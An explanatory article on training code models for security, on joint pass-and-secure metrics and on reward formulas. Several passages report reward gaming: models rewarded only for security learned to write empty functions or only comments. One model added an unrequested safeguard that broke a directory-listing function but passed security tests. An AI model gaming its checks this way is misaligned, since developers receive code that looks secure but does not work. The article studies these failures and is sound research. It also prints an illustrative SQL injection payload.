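# Security Rewards and Working Code: The Trade-off in Training Code Models

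## Why secure code and working code can come apart

A code model is a large language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary language. Its users want at least programs that do what the description asks, which researchers call functional correctness, and that don't give an attacker a way in. Early code models often failed on security. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) cites an evaluation of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, in which 40 percent of its programs for security-relevant tasks contained dangerous vulnerabilities. Models have become far better programmers since then, but *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on single functions, recent models and coding agents still produced some code that did not meet the specification and some that worked but remained open to attack.

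Several research groups have tried to train models to write code with fewer vulnerabilities. One common method gives the model a security reward for code in which a security check finds no problems, and a functional reward for code that passes functional tests. These rewards can conflict, because the easiest way to satisfy a security check is often to write code that does less or doesn't work. Most of the published experiments use open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

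### One function in four versions

Suppose a web shop keeps its catalogue in a database, and a programmer asks a model for a Python function that returns every product priced between two amounts. Visitors type the amounts into a form. The function has to build a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. A sound version looks like this:

```python
def products_by_price(db, low, high):
    query = "SELECT name FROM products WHERE price >= ? AND price <= ?"
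    return db.execute(query, (low, high)).fetchall()
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the query and the visitor's two amounts separately, so whatever the visitor typed can only be used as a value to compare prices with. Programmers call this a parameterized query.

An injectable version pastes the visitor's text straight into the query:

```python
def products_by_price(db, low, high):
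    query = f"SELECT name FROM products WHERE price >= {low} AND price <= {high}"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The results are identical for ordinary amounts, but the visitor now controls part of the query. If the database has a `users` table with a `password` column, someone who enters `20 UNION SELECT password FROM users` as the higher amount gets the shop's passwords along with the products. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites.

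A wrong version keeps the placeholders but uses `OR` where the sound version has `AND`. Every price is above the lower amount or below the higher one, so the function returns the whole catalogue whatever the visitor asks for. It leaks no passwords, but it is useless as a price filter. The last version is both broken and unsafe because it has the wrong condition and pastes in the visitor's text.

During training, a model can learn to write secure code before it learns to write working code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote one price query at three points in a training run that rewarded both security and functionality. At first the model pasted user input into the query and wrote `AND` where the task called for `OR`. Later it used placeholders for the input but still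 had the condition wrong. By the end it used placeholders and the right condition, and it also converted the inputs to numbers. The security score levelled off earlier in training than the functional score did. One plausible reason is that the model can use placeholders in every database task but has to read each task closely to get the condition right.

### Checking function and checking security

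The usual check of functional correctness is a unit test, a short piece of code that calls the function with chosen inputs and compares the result with a known answer. For the price function, a test could set up a catalogue (a pencil at 2, a notebook at 12, a lamp at 18, a chair at 40), request products between 10 and 20, and check that the function returns the notebook and the lamp. The sound and the injectable versions pass, while both versions with the wrong condition return all four products and fail. The pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass all their functional tests.

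Such tests require care with the task as well as the code. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted existing security tasks to make the answers testable. One task told the model to "unsubscribe" an email address, which could mean several things, so they specified deleting the address from the database. They also switched the database tasks to SQLite, which stores a database as an ordinary file, so that each test could create its own small database and inspect it afterwards.

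A normal unit test uses the inputs that a normal customer would enter. The notebook-and-lamp test does not expose the flaw in the injectable version, and neither would any number of additional tests with sensible prices.

The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong in code security is MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, officially named "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". Others include reading past the end of an array (CWE-125) and letting a user reach files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22). A CWE number identifies the kind of failure but not how to write the code properly. Patir and colleagues point out that one weakness may call for several defensive practices at once, while one practice, such as checking inputs, may guard against many weaknesses.

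There are two main ways to find a weakness in a program. The first is to use a static analyzer, which examines the source code without running it. Simple analyzers look for risky constructs. Bandit, a tool for Python, flags calls such as `eval` (which executes any text as code), unsafe ways of launching other programs, and weak cryptography, as *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes. More elaborate analyzers trace data. Yao and colleagues' detector treats user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks, and follows every path through the program to see whether an input can reach a database call without passing a safeguard. In the injectable version, such a path runs from `high` through the text of the query to `db.execute`. The placeholders in the sound version block this path.

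Static analyzers can miss real vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. The most common one in this research is CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that it can miss more than 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In one of their examples, CodeQL fails to flag a function that runs any shell script the user supplies. Yao and colleagues tuned their own detector to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible, accepting some false alarms. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, object to using analyzers during training because they are slow, cover a fixed list of weaknesses, and often need code that compiles, which a single function may not. They instead trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to judge security.

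A security test runs the program on hostile input and checks whether the attack succeeds. For the price function, it would submit the password query above and look for passwords in the output. This is more direct evidence than an analyzer's report, and Patir and colleagues warn that an analyzer can miss a flaw that a real attack would expose. However, somebody has to write attacks for each task, and the test covers only the attacks they thought of.

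### How training changes what a model writes

A language model writes a program one token (a word or fragment of one) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Training shifts those probabilities. Three training methods appear repeatedly in research on secure code.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make example answers more likely. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected real security fixes from GitHub for *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, pairing each function before the fix with the version after it. One pair differs only in the length of an encryption key, which is 1024 bits in the insecure version and 2048 in the secure one. Their method, SafeCoder, raises the probability of the tokens that make the secure version secure, lowers the probability of the tokens that make the insecure version insecure, and combines this with ordinary instruction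 tuning.

Preference optimization also uses pairs, but it trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known version, which needs no reinforcement learning and uses a simple loss function. In secure coding, the sound price function would be the preferred answer and the injectable one the rejected answer. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the general approach, using tasks that provoke vulnerable code and then fixes for that code. The quality of the pairs matters a great deal, because if the "secure" answer in a pair is the version with `OR` in it, the model learns to favour that version.

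Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. The model writes several programs, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring programs more likely. Yao and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which typically trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the model's expected score. PPO raises the probability of programs that beat the estimate and lowers the probability of those that fall short. It also clips the training objective to remove the incentive for very large changes in a single step (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

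The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same question, so it does not need that second network, which is typically as large as the model itself. An answer becomes more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. Because the method depends on that comparison, developers often sample many more answers per prompt than with PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

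Fine-tuning and preference pairs train a model toward programs that somebody selected in advance. Reinforcement learning can move the model toward any program that scores well, including ones that no one would have chosen as an example.

### Nothing there, nothing wrong

Consider a fifth answer to the shop's request:

```python
def products_by_price(db, low, high):
    pass
```

This function does nothing. A static analyzer finds no path from the visitor to the database because there is no database call. A security test that attacks the function gets no passwords back. The function passes both checks because they test for the presence of something bad.

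Deleting code can remove even a weakness that consists of a missing safeguard. He and Vechev use a C example in which a program requests a block of memory and then writes to it without checking that the request succeeded (CWE-476). The missing check is a weakness only because the program goes on to use the memory, so deleting the code that uses it also removes the weakness.

Suppose that during training the model produces all five price functions in one GRPO group, and the only reward is 1 for passing a security test and 0 for failing it. The average reward is 0.6.

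| Program | Unit test | Security test | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | pass | pass | +0.4 |
| Injectable | pass | fail | −0.6 |
| Wrong condition | fail | pass | +0.4 |
| Wrong condition and injectable | fail | fail | −0.6 |
| Empty | fail | pass | +0.4 |

When the reward measures only security, an empty function earns the same reward as a secure function that works. The empty function is also short and requires no understanding of the task, so a model that tries it at all will easily learn to repeat it.

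In early experiments with tasks from the PurpleLLaMA security benchmark, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code quality, by which they mean that their detector found no defects. The model learned to output empty code or nothing but comments. They report this in one sentence without figures, so we know the failure occurs but little about how often or how fast. Because of this failure, they added a functional reward and called the combined score a hybrid reward. Wu and colleagues guarded against the same failure in their training, noting that empty code would always count as safe.

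Pushing a model toward secure code can stop the code from working, even without reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files with random numbers in them, and its answer passed every unit test but let a user write outside the permitted folder. They then applied CodeGuard+, Fu and colleagues' method, which steers the model's choice of tokens toward secure patterns without changing its weights. The new answer contained the import lines and the function's first line but no body, so it would have passed any of the security checks.

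### Two sets of tasks

For a while, the standard evaluations tested security and function on separate sets of problems, so they could not show whether the secure programs worked. SVEN, the method in He and Vechev's 2023 paper, trains an add-on about 0.1 percent of a model's size to steer the model toward secure code. He and Vechev measured security by running CodeQL on programs for 18 test scenarios covering nine CWEs, and function with HumanEval, a general set of programming problems with unit tests. For a model of 2.7 billion parameters, the share of programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerability rose from 59.1 to 92.3 percent, while the chance of solving a HumanEval problem in a single attempt fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent. He and Vechev judged reductions of this kind minor, though this one is a relative loss of about a sixth.

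SVEN's security score left out programs that did not compile or parse. This filter removes gibberish but not code that parses and does nothing, such as a Python function whose body is only `pass`.

He and colleagues tested SafeCoder in a similar way in 2024, using 60 security scenarios and two general benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. With CodeLlama-7B, adding SafeCoder to ordinary instruction training raised the secure rate from 66.6 to 91.2 percent, while the HumanEval score fell only from 36.8 to 35.9. They called the result "security-for-free".

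The two numbers come from different programs written for different tasks, so we cannot tell from them how many programs were both secure and working. If 90 of 100 programs are secure and 50 of the same 100 work, at least 40 must be both. If the 90 and the 50 come from separate sets, there is no such minimum, and it is possible that none of the secure programs work.

Researchers tested security and correctness separately for practical reasons. Dai and colleagues explain that most security task sets came without unit tests, while the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP are too simple to lead a model to write vulnerable code, so nearly all the answers count as secure. Fu and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that security scores of this kind give "a false sense of security", wrote unit tests for 91 security-relevant prompts covering 34 CWEs. With these tests, researchers could run both checks on the same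 program and report a joint rate, the share of programs that pass both. The tests also made later audits of SVEN and SafeCoder possible.

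## How joint scores are calculated and where they disagree

After both checks, a program works and is secure, works but is insecure, is secure but doesn't work, or fails both. Researchers combine the counts of these four groups into a single number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which model looks better.

Take two imaginary models that each write one program for each of the same 100 tasks.

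| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 30 | 22 |
| Works but is insecure | 30 | 8 |
| Secure but doesn't work | 20 | 58 |
| Neither | 20 | 12 |

The simplest scores follow from these counts by division or subtraction.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | working programs ÷ all programs | 60% | 30% |
| Secure rate | secure programs ÷ all programs | 50% | 80% |
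| Joint rate | programs that are both ÷ all programs | 30% | 22% |
| Secure@Pass | programs that are both ÷ working programs | 50% | 73% |
| Functionality-security gap | pass rate − joint rate | 30 points | 8 points |

Model B scores higher on the secure rate and Secure@Pass and has a smaller gap, but a developer with 100 tasks gets 30 usable programs from Model A and only 22 from Model B. The gap is the share of programs that work but are open to attack, and Model B's is small largely because few of its programs work. A model that never wrote a working program would have a gap of zero. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap to track models across releases, and prints the pass rate and the joint rate next to it so that readers can see which of the two changed.

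Real comparisons can look much like this one. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) reprints results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with and without INDICT, a system in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic comment on the model's code. INDICT raised the secure rate from 68.7 to 84.4 percent but cut the pass rate from 85.1 to 48.1 percent, and the joint rate fell from 61.2 to 40.4 percent.

The secure rate that He and Vechev used for SVEN has a further weakness, because they removed duplicate programs before counting. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes ten programs, nine of them identical and vulnerable and one secure. Removing duplicates leaves two programs, so the secure rate is 50 percent, although a developer would find only one secure program in ten. They also show a SVEN-tuned model answering a request to ping a web address with only comments, which also count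 as secure. Despite these objections, *CAT-RAG* (October 2026) still uses the secure rate as its primary metric, with the joint score as a further check.

### Why the two separate rates don't give the joint rate

When both rates come from the same programs, they set a minimum and a maximum for the joint rate. If 60 percent of the programs work and 50 percent are secure, as with Model A, the minimum is 10 percent, which happens when no program is both broken and insecure. The maximum is 50 percent, which happens when every secure program works. In general:

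```
max(0, pass + secure − 1)  ≤  joint  ≤  min(pass, secure)
```

Model B's joint rate could be anything from 10 to 30 percent, so the two separate rates alone are not enough to tell which model has the higher joint rate.

Multiplying the two rates gives the correct joint score only if working programs are exactly as likely to be secure as broken ones. This is true of Model A, where half of each group is secure, so 0.6 × 0.5 gives the correct 30 percent. In Model B, 73 percent of the working programs and 83 percent of the broken ones are secure, so the product (24 percent) is slightly too high.

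With real models the error can be much larger, and it seems to depend on how researchers check security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 security-relevant tasks, with functional tests and security tests that run the program. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives all three rates on those tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are the ones above from Gadey and colleagues. They were measured on CodeGuard+, Fu and colleagues' task set, which checks security with CodeQL. All numbers are percentages.

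| Model and tasks | Pass | Secure | Lowest possible joint rate | Product | Highest possible joint rate | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, CWEval | 84.7 | 81.2 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, CWEval | 70.9 | 52.3 | 23.2 | 37.1 | 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeGuard+ | 85.1 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with INDICT, CodeGuard+ | 48.1 | 84.4 | 32.5 | 40.6 | 48.1 | 40.4 |

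On CWEval, the joint rate is at or near its ceiling, and the product is 12 or 13 points below it. On CodeGuard+, the product is close to the joint rate. A likely reason is that CWEval's security tests check a program's output as well as looking for signs of a successful attack, so a program that does nothing will often fail them, whereas CodeQL has nothing to flag in such a program.

Running the program does not remove the problem entirely. One CWEval task asks for a function that lists the contents of a folder the user names. Given a prompt with worked examples from other tasks, the model GPT-OSS-20B wrote a version that refused every path starting from the root of the file system and returned an empty string for folders that existed and were readable. All five of the model's attempts passed the security test, but only one passed the functional test. The model broke the function by adding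 a safeguard that nobody asked for, rather than by deleting functionality.

### One attempt or fifty

A model can give different answers to the same task, so researchers usually collect several and estimate the chance that at least one of *k* answers would succeed. If *c* of the *n* answers to a task succeeded, the estimate is:

```
score@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

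C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers that all failed, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* picks fail. If success means passing the functional tests, the score is pass@k, which CWEval calls func@k. If answers must also pass the security checks, Fu and colleagues call the score Secure-Pass@k, and CWEval calls it func-sec@k. These two scores use the same arithmetic but different security checks.

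A score's name does not always show what it measures. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) defines func-sec@k as the share of working programs that have a vulnerability, so a lower number is better in that paper.

When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of successful answers. Larger values of *k* measure the chance that at least one of *k* answers succeeds. For example, a model that always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest scores 50 percent at any *k*. A model that succeeds on 5 of 100 answers to every task scores 5 percent at *k* = 1 but 97 percent at *k* = 50, because a random half of its answers to any task will almost always include a successful one.

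In Peng and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Llama 3.1 8B on func-sec at k = 1, by 38.1 to 26.5 percent. At k = 50, the small Llama model is slightly ahead, by 60.3 to 59.4 percent.

Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 answers per task and report scores at k = 1 and k = 50. They take k = 1 to represent the single answer that a developer typically accepts, and k = 50 to show whether a model can produce a working and secure program. At k = 1, the gap between the functional and joint scores is the share of programs that work but are insecure. At k = 50, it is the expected share of tasks for which fifty attempts include a working program but none that is also secure.

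A high func-sec@50 is also harder to use than a high func@50. A developer with fifty programs and a set of unit tests can run the tests and keep whatever passes. To find one that is also secure, the developer needs a security test too, and Peng and colleagues note that vulnerabilities in working code often go unnoticed, especially by people who aren't security experts. Without a security test, the developer's chance of choosing a secure program is roughly the share of working programs that are secure.

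### Security among the working programs

That chance is what Secure@Pass measures. Fu and colleagues define it task by task. If *w* of the answers to a task work and *b* of those are also secure, then:

```
secure@k_pass = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(w − b, k) / C(w, k) ]
```

At k = 1, each task contributes b/w, or zero if it has no working answer. The choice of zero matters more than it seems to.

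Model B's 73 percent came from pooling, which divides its 22 secure working programs by its 30 working ones. Under Fu and colleagues' rule, with one program per task, every task scores either one or zero. The 70 tasks where Model B has no working program count as zeros, which lowers its average to 22 percent. Model A gets 30 percent by the same method. These averages equal the joint rates, and Model B no longer leads.

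The two methods can also give different results when there are five answers per task. Gadey and colleagues use the task-by-task version, with zeros, and report 61.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without any security help. The pooled version, which divides the model's joint rate of 61.3 percent by its pass rate of 85.1 percent, gives 72.0 percent. Santos de Moura and colleagues pool the programs and report a Conditional Vulnerability Rate, the share of working programs that are insecure. They leave the rate undefined where a model has no working program for a type of weakness.

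Pooling gives the better estimate of how risky a working program is, but it doesn't measure how often a model produces one. A model that wrote a single working program in 100 attempts would score 100 percent if that program were secure. The comparison between models is also uneven, since each model's working programs may come from different tasks. If Model B's programs work only on easy tasks, and easy tasks offer fewer chances to write insecure code, its 73 percent partly reflects how easy those tasks are.

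*DeepGuard* (2026) therefore treats the score as a diagnostic and uses Secure-Pass@k as its primary measure. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) does the same because the joint score penalizes both vulnerable code that works and secure code that doesn't.

### Credit for code that half works

In the scores described so far, a program either works or doesn't. Dai et al. and Wu et al. instead give partial credit for passing some of the tests, but a program earns zero if the security check finds a problem, however many tests it passes.

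Dai and colleagues' score is SAFE@k, short for Security and Functionality Evaluation. With *t* as the share of unit tests that a program passes, the score for one task is:

```
SAFE@k = average over the k programs of [ secure × (e^t − 1) / (e − 1) ]
```

Here *secure* is 1 or 0, and e is the constant of about 2.718. Dividing by e − 1 means a perfect program scores 1. Dai and colleagues chose an exponential curve, in which each additional test passed adds more to the score than the one before, to encourage higher pass rates. SAFE@k averages the *k* programs, so it does not behave like Secure-Pass@k as *k* grows. If one of five programs is perfect and the other four are insecure, Secure-Pass@5 is 1 and SAFE@5 is 0.2.

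Wu and colleagues use the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which has no curve:

```
ESR = average over tasks of [ secure × f ]
```

The functionality score *f* runs from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues for ESR, but func-sec@k, the joint score defined in CWEval, gives no partial credit. The three scores treat a secure program as follows.

| Share of tests passed | Secure-Pass@1 | SAFE@1 | ESR |
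|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The meaning of *f* depends on the benchmark. On CWEval, it is the share of unit tests passed. CyberSecEval, the other benchmark, has no unit tests, so Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade each program from 0 to 5 and divided the grade by five. Their headline ESR averages the two benchmarks, so it mixes test results with a model's grades.

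The limits on the joint rate also apply to ESR, with the average of *f* in place of the pass rate, and multiplying the two averages is no safer a way to estimate it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before any security training, the product on CWEval is 20.2 percent, well below the measured ESR of 32.9 percent, because the model's secure programs worked better than its average program. On CyberSecEval, the product is 33.4 percent and the ESR is 32.0 percent, because the secure programs worked slightly worse than average.

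### Is nearly finished code worth anything?

Dai and colleagues introduced SAFE because they consider Secure-Pass@k too restrictive. Secure-Pass@k gives no credit to a program that does most of the task but lacks a few simple lines, even though, they argue, a developer could still use that program with little effort.

Fu and colleagues reason that developers accept correct code, so they see no value in a secure program that fails its tests. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument for ESR, that people are unlikely to adopt code that fails its functional requirements, however secure it is. But ESR gives half credit to a program that fails half of its tests, even though that program also fails its requirements.

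The case for partial credit is strongest when the tests are unreliable. Suppose a task has eight tests and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a correct program. If those errors are independent, a correct and secure program loses all its credit about 15 percent of the time under the strict score, but loses only 2 percent of its credit on average under ESR. Adding more such tests raises the chance of losing all credit under the strict score but doesn't change the average loss under ESR.

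This could matter for SecCodePLT+, one of the two task sets in Dai and colleagues' study. A language model wrote the test inputs, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. GPT-4o passed 23.9 percent of the tests but passed every test on only 8.7 percent of the tasks. Some of that difference may come from tests that can be passed only by matching incidental details of the reference solution, although Dai and colleagues inspected the tests and corrected faulty ones.

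In the same data, the two kinds of score disagree. Dai and colleagues applied PromSec, a method that keeps revising the prompt until an analyzer reports no more problems, to GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+. Secure-Pass@1 fell from 3.99 to 3.49 percent, or from about 48 to 42 of 1,201 programs, while SAFE@1 rose from 10.7 to 12.3 percent. The share of individual tests passed also fell, so SAFE must have risen because programs that work only in part became more secure.

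Dai and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a smaller model, CodeLlama, where PromSec beat another method on SAFE and lost to it on the strict score. They concluded that PromSec's programs tend to be secure and close to the intended task, but the SAFE score can't establish that they are close. In the GPT-4o result, about 106 points of SAFE credit remain after subtracting the 42 fully working programs. That total could come from around 160 secure programs that each pass three quarters of their tests, or from around 640 that each pass one quarter. Programs in the first group might need only a few more lines, but most of those in the second would probably need rewriting.

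Another finding by Dai and colleagues counts against the idea that these programs are nearly finished. Using DeepSeek-Coder as the model, they examined cases in which a security method had turned a working but insecure program into a secure but broken one. Each method had simply removed the vulnerable code in 60 to 92 percent of its cases.

Removing code also makes the security half of a partial score less reliable. Suppose the database call is deleted from the price function in the previous section. A security check finds nothing wrong, but the developer still has to write the query, which is the only place where SQL injection can happen. If the developer pastes the visitor's text into the query, the finished function is injectable, even though the incomplete version was rated secure. If a program lacks only a line of formatting, the secure rating would probably still hold after the line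 is added, so partial credit makes more sense.

### Partial credit depends on who wrote the tests

The share of tests a program passes also depends on how many tests cover each requirement. For example, the price function that keeps its placeholders but uses `OR` instead of `AND` always returns the whole catalogue. It fails the notebook-and-lamp test, which searches for products priced between 10 and 20, but would pass a test that searches between 0 and 50, because all four products in the test catalogue fall in that range.

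This function therefore scores 0.75 under ESR and 0.65 under SAFE on a suite with three wide ranges and one narrow one. On a suite with three narrow ranges and one wide one, the same function scores 0.25 under ESR and 0.17 under SAFE. Its strict score is zero on both suites.

Tests that expect an error are a particular problem, since code that does nothing useful can pass them. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, built a benchmark called CodeSecEval and print the full test suite for one of its tasks. The task is to load data from pickle, a Python storage format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. The secure solution accepts only JSON, a plain-text format, and refuses everything else. The suite has eight checks:

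- Four supply valid JSON and expect the right value back.
- One supplies malformed JSON and expects an error.
- One supplies text of the wrong type and expects an error.
- One supplies a pickle and expects an error.
- One passes an extra argument and expects an error.

A function whose body is only `pass` passes two of the eight checks. It returns `None`, which is the right answer when the input is the JSON value `null`, and Python itself raises the error for the extra argument. A function that raises a `ValueError` on every input passes three, including the check that it rejects a pickle, the attack that the task is about. Scoring this suite by the share of checks passed would give the function that rejects everything 0.38 under ESR and 0.26 under SAFE.

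Wang and colleagues avoid this because their main score, Pass@k, requires a program to pass every check. Their suites average 3.63 functional and 4.66 security checks per task, so a partial score over the whole suite would count security twice. A program would have to be secure to get any credit, and security checks would also make up more than half of the "functionality" score.

The strict score also depends on the tests, since one bad test can make a correct program fail. But once the tests cover the task properly, its errors are mostly rejections of correct programs, and useless code earns nothing. With partial credit, useless code can earn a quarter or more of the marks, and a model can raise its score by learning to write it. The strict joint rate at k = 1 is therefore the better measure of how much code a developer can use as it stands. Partial credit is still informative on hard tasks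 where hardly any program passes every test, provided that the tests in *f* are purely functional and an empty function run through them scores close to zero.

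## What each reward formula favours

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for every program the model writes, so a training scheme that checks both security and function has to combine the two results. The formula it uses determines how much working code a model can give up in exchange for a clean security check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, found that optimising a single automated quality signal invites the kind of gaming that produced Yao and colleagues' empty programs. Before training a model, one can use the formula alone to estimate how well a second, functional reward should prevent this.

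### Adding the two scores

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Yao and colleagues use one in their system, REAL:

```
reward = a × security + (1 − a) × share of tests passed
```

Security is 1 if Yao and colleagues' detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, so fixing one of two weaknesses doesn't raise the reward. Code that doesn't run gets −1 instead of the sum. Yao and colleagues don't give a number for *a*, but they describe the two rewards as "averaged", which implies 0.5. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) states a weight of 0.5 for the same kind of sum, including a version that uses REAL's analyzer. *SecureCodeRL* puts 0.6 on function and 0.4 on security to favour working code slightly.

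Suppose a model has a vulnerable program that passes a share *p* of its tests, and a rewrite removes the vulnerability but passes only a share *q*. The rewrite gains *a* for security and loses (1 − a)(p − q) for function, so it raises the reward whenever:

```
p − q < a / (1 − a)
```

| Weight on security, *a* | Loss of tests at which a security fix stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
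| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

When security and tests have equal weight, a vulnerable program that passes all ten of its tests scores 0.5, and a safe one that passes a single test scores 0.55. A safe program that fails every test ties with a vulnerable one that passes them all. If *a*, the weight on security, is above 0.5, a security fix always raises the reward, even if the program then fails every test.

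This calculation assumes a perfect detector. If the detector catches a share *d* of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a fix raises the security score by only d − f on average, and the break-even becomes (d − f) × a / (1 − a). With 80 percent caught and 10 percent wrongly flagged, a fix at equal weights raises the reward only if it breaks less than 70 percent of the tests. This lower break-even discourages fixes that break many tests, but the detector's errors also favour deletion over repair on the security score. A real repair earns 0.9 on average because it is sometimes wrongly flagged, while deleting everything earns 1 because an empty function contains nothing to flag.

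An empty function also avoids the −1 for code that doesn't run, because a function whose body is only `pass` still runs. With equal weights, it scores 0.5, three quarters of the way from the lowest possible reward to the highest.

Whether a model is better off giving up and writing an empty function depends on how good its real attempts are. If they are secure with probability *s* and pass a share *t* of the tests on average, their average reward at equal weights is (s + t)/2, while an empty function scores 0.5. Real attempts therefore score higher only if *s* and *t* add up to more than 1. Before any training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model in Yao and colleagues' experiments wrote secure code for 36 percent of the tasks they adapted from a general security benchmark, and passed every test on 13 percent. Its average share of tests passed was probably higher than 13 percent, but it would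 have to exceed 64 percent for the model's ordinary attempts to beat an empty function. On their SQL tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 88 percent secure and 65 percent working, so giving up would have lowered its average reward.

A program that is secure and works still earns the full reward of 1, so a model that sometimes writes one can learn to write more of them instead of empty code. Training with the combined reward did not make even the smallest model settle on empty code, though the formula gives the weakest models the strongest incentive to do so.

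### Five rules and four programs

A weighted sum is one way to combine the scores. The table compares five rules on four programs. The first two rows use the published weights with the plain share of tests passed. The last three rows are illustrations, not published schemes for secure code.

| Rule | Works but vulnerable | Safe but fails every test | Safe, passes 80% of tests | Works and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
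| Equal weights (REAL) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.6 function, 0.4 security (SecureCodeRL's weights) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Security × share of tests passed (illustration) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All or nothing (illustration) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Security paid only after all tests pass (illustration) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

In the last row, half of the reward is the share of tests passed, and a program gets the other half only if it is secure and passes every test.

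All five rules give the top score to a program that works and is safe, but they differ in how they score the attempts of a model that can't yet write one reliably. The 0.6/0.4 sum ranks a working but vulnerable program above a safe one that does nothing, and ranks a safe program that fails a fifth of its tests well above both.

Multiplying the scores, as ESR does for each program, removes the reward for empty code but doesn't prevent damaging repairs. A vulnerable program scores zero, so a repair that passes one test in ten counts as an improvement even if the original passed all ten. Only the last rule always penalises a repair that breaks a test in a working program. Under that rule, however, security has no effect on the reward until a program passes every test, so a model that rarely writes such programs learns almost nothing about security.

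The closest published comparison of such rules concerns speed instead of security. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems and varied how the reward combined correctness with running time. The results below are for rewards that rank a program's speed against human solutions, with a correctness-only run for comparison.

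| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of the two | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Gated: speed counts only if the program is correct | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| All or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% |

The sum lowered the model's correctness by about 11 points and still produced fewer fast, correct programs than the stricter rules did. Chambon and colleagues explain that a sum partly rewards code that is fast but wrong. The parallel with security is close, since a function that does nothing is both very fast and free of vulnerabilities. It is imperfect because a correct program can usually be made faster without changing its results, while a security fix often has to change what the program does with some inputs.

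In a gated reward, raising the share of the reward range reserved for correctness from half to three quarters did not improve correctness, which slipped from 47.6 to 46.4 percent. The share of fast, correct programs also fell, from 24.3 to 21.4 percent. In these runs, the choice between a sum and a gate mattered much more than the weights within the gate.

Before training, Chambon and colleagues screened their formulas in a simulator that scored human solutions of known quality with each formula, to check whether better solutions earned higher rewards. The less steadily a formula's reward rose with quality, the worse the model trained on it tended to perform on a strict speed test (rank correlation −0.83). The same screening would work for a security reward, given a set of programs with known vulnerabilities and test results.

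### Why strict rules can leave little to learn

Strict rules also have a drawback. GRPO judges each answer against its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, it is easy to work out how often this happens. If each answer succeeds with probability *p* and a group has *G* answers, then, as *AMDKernelVault* (2026) shows:

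```
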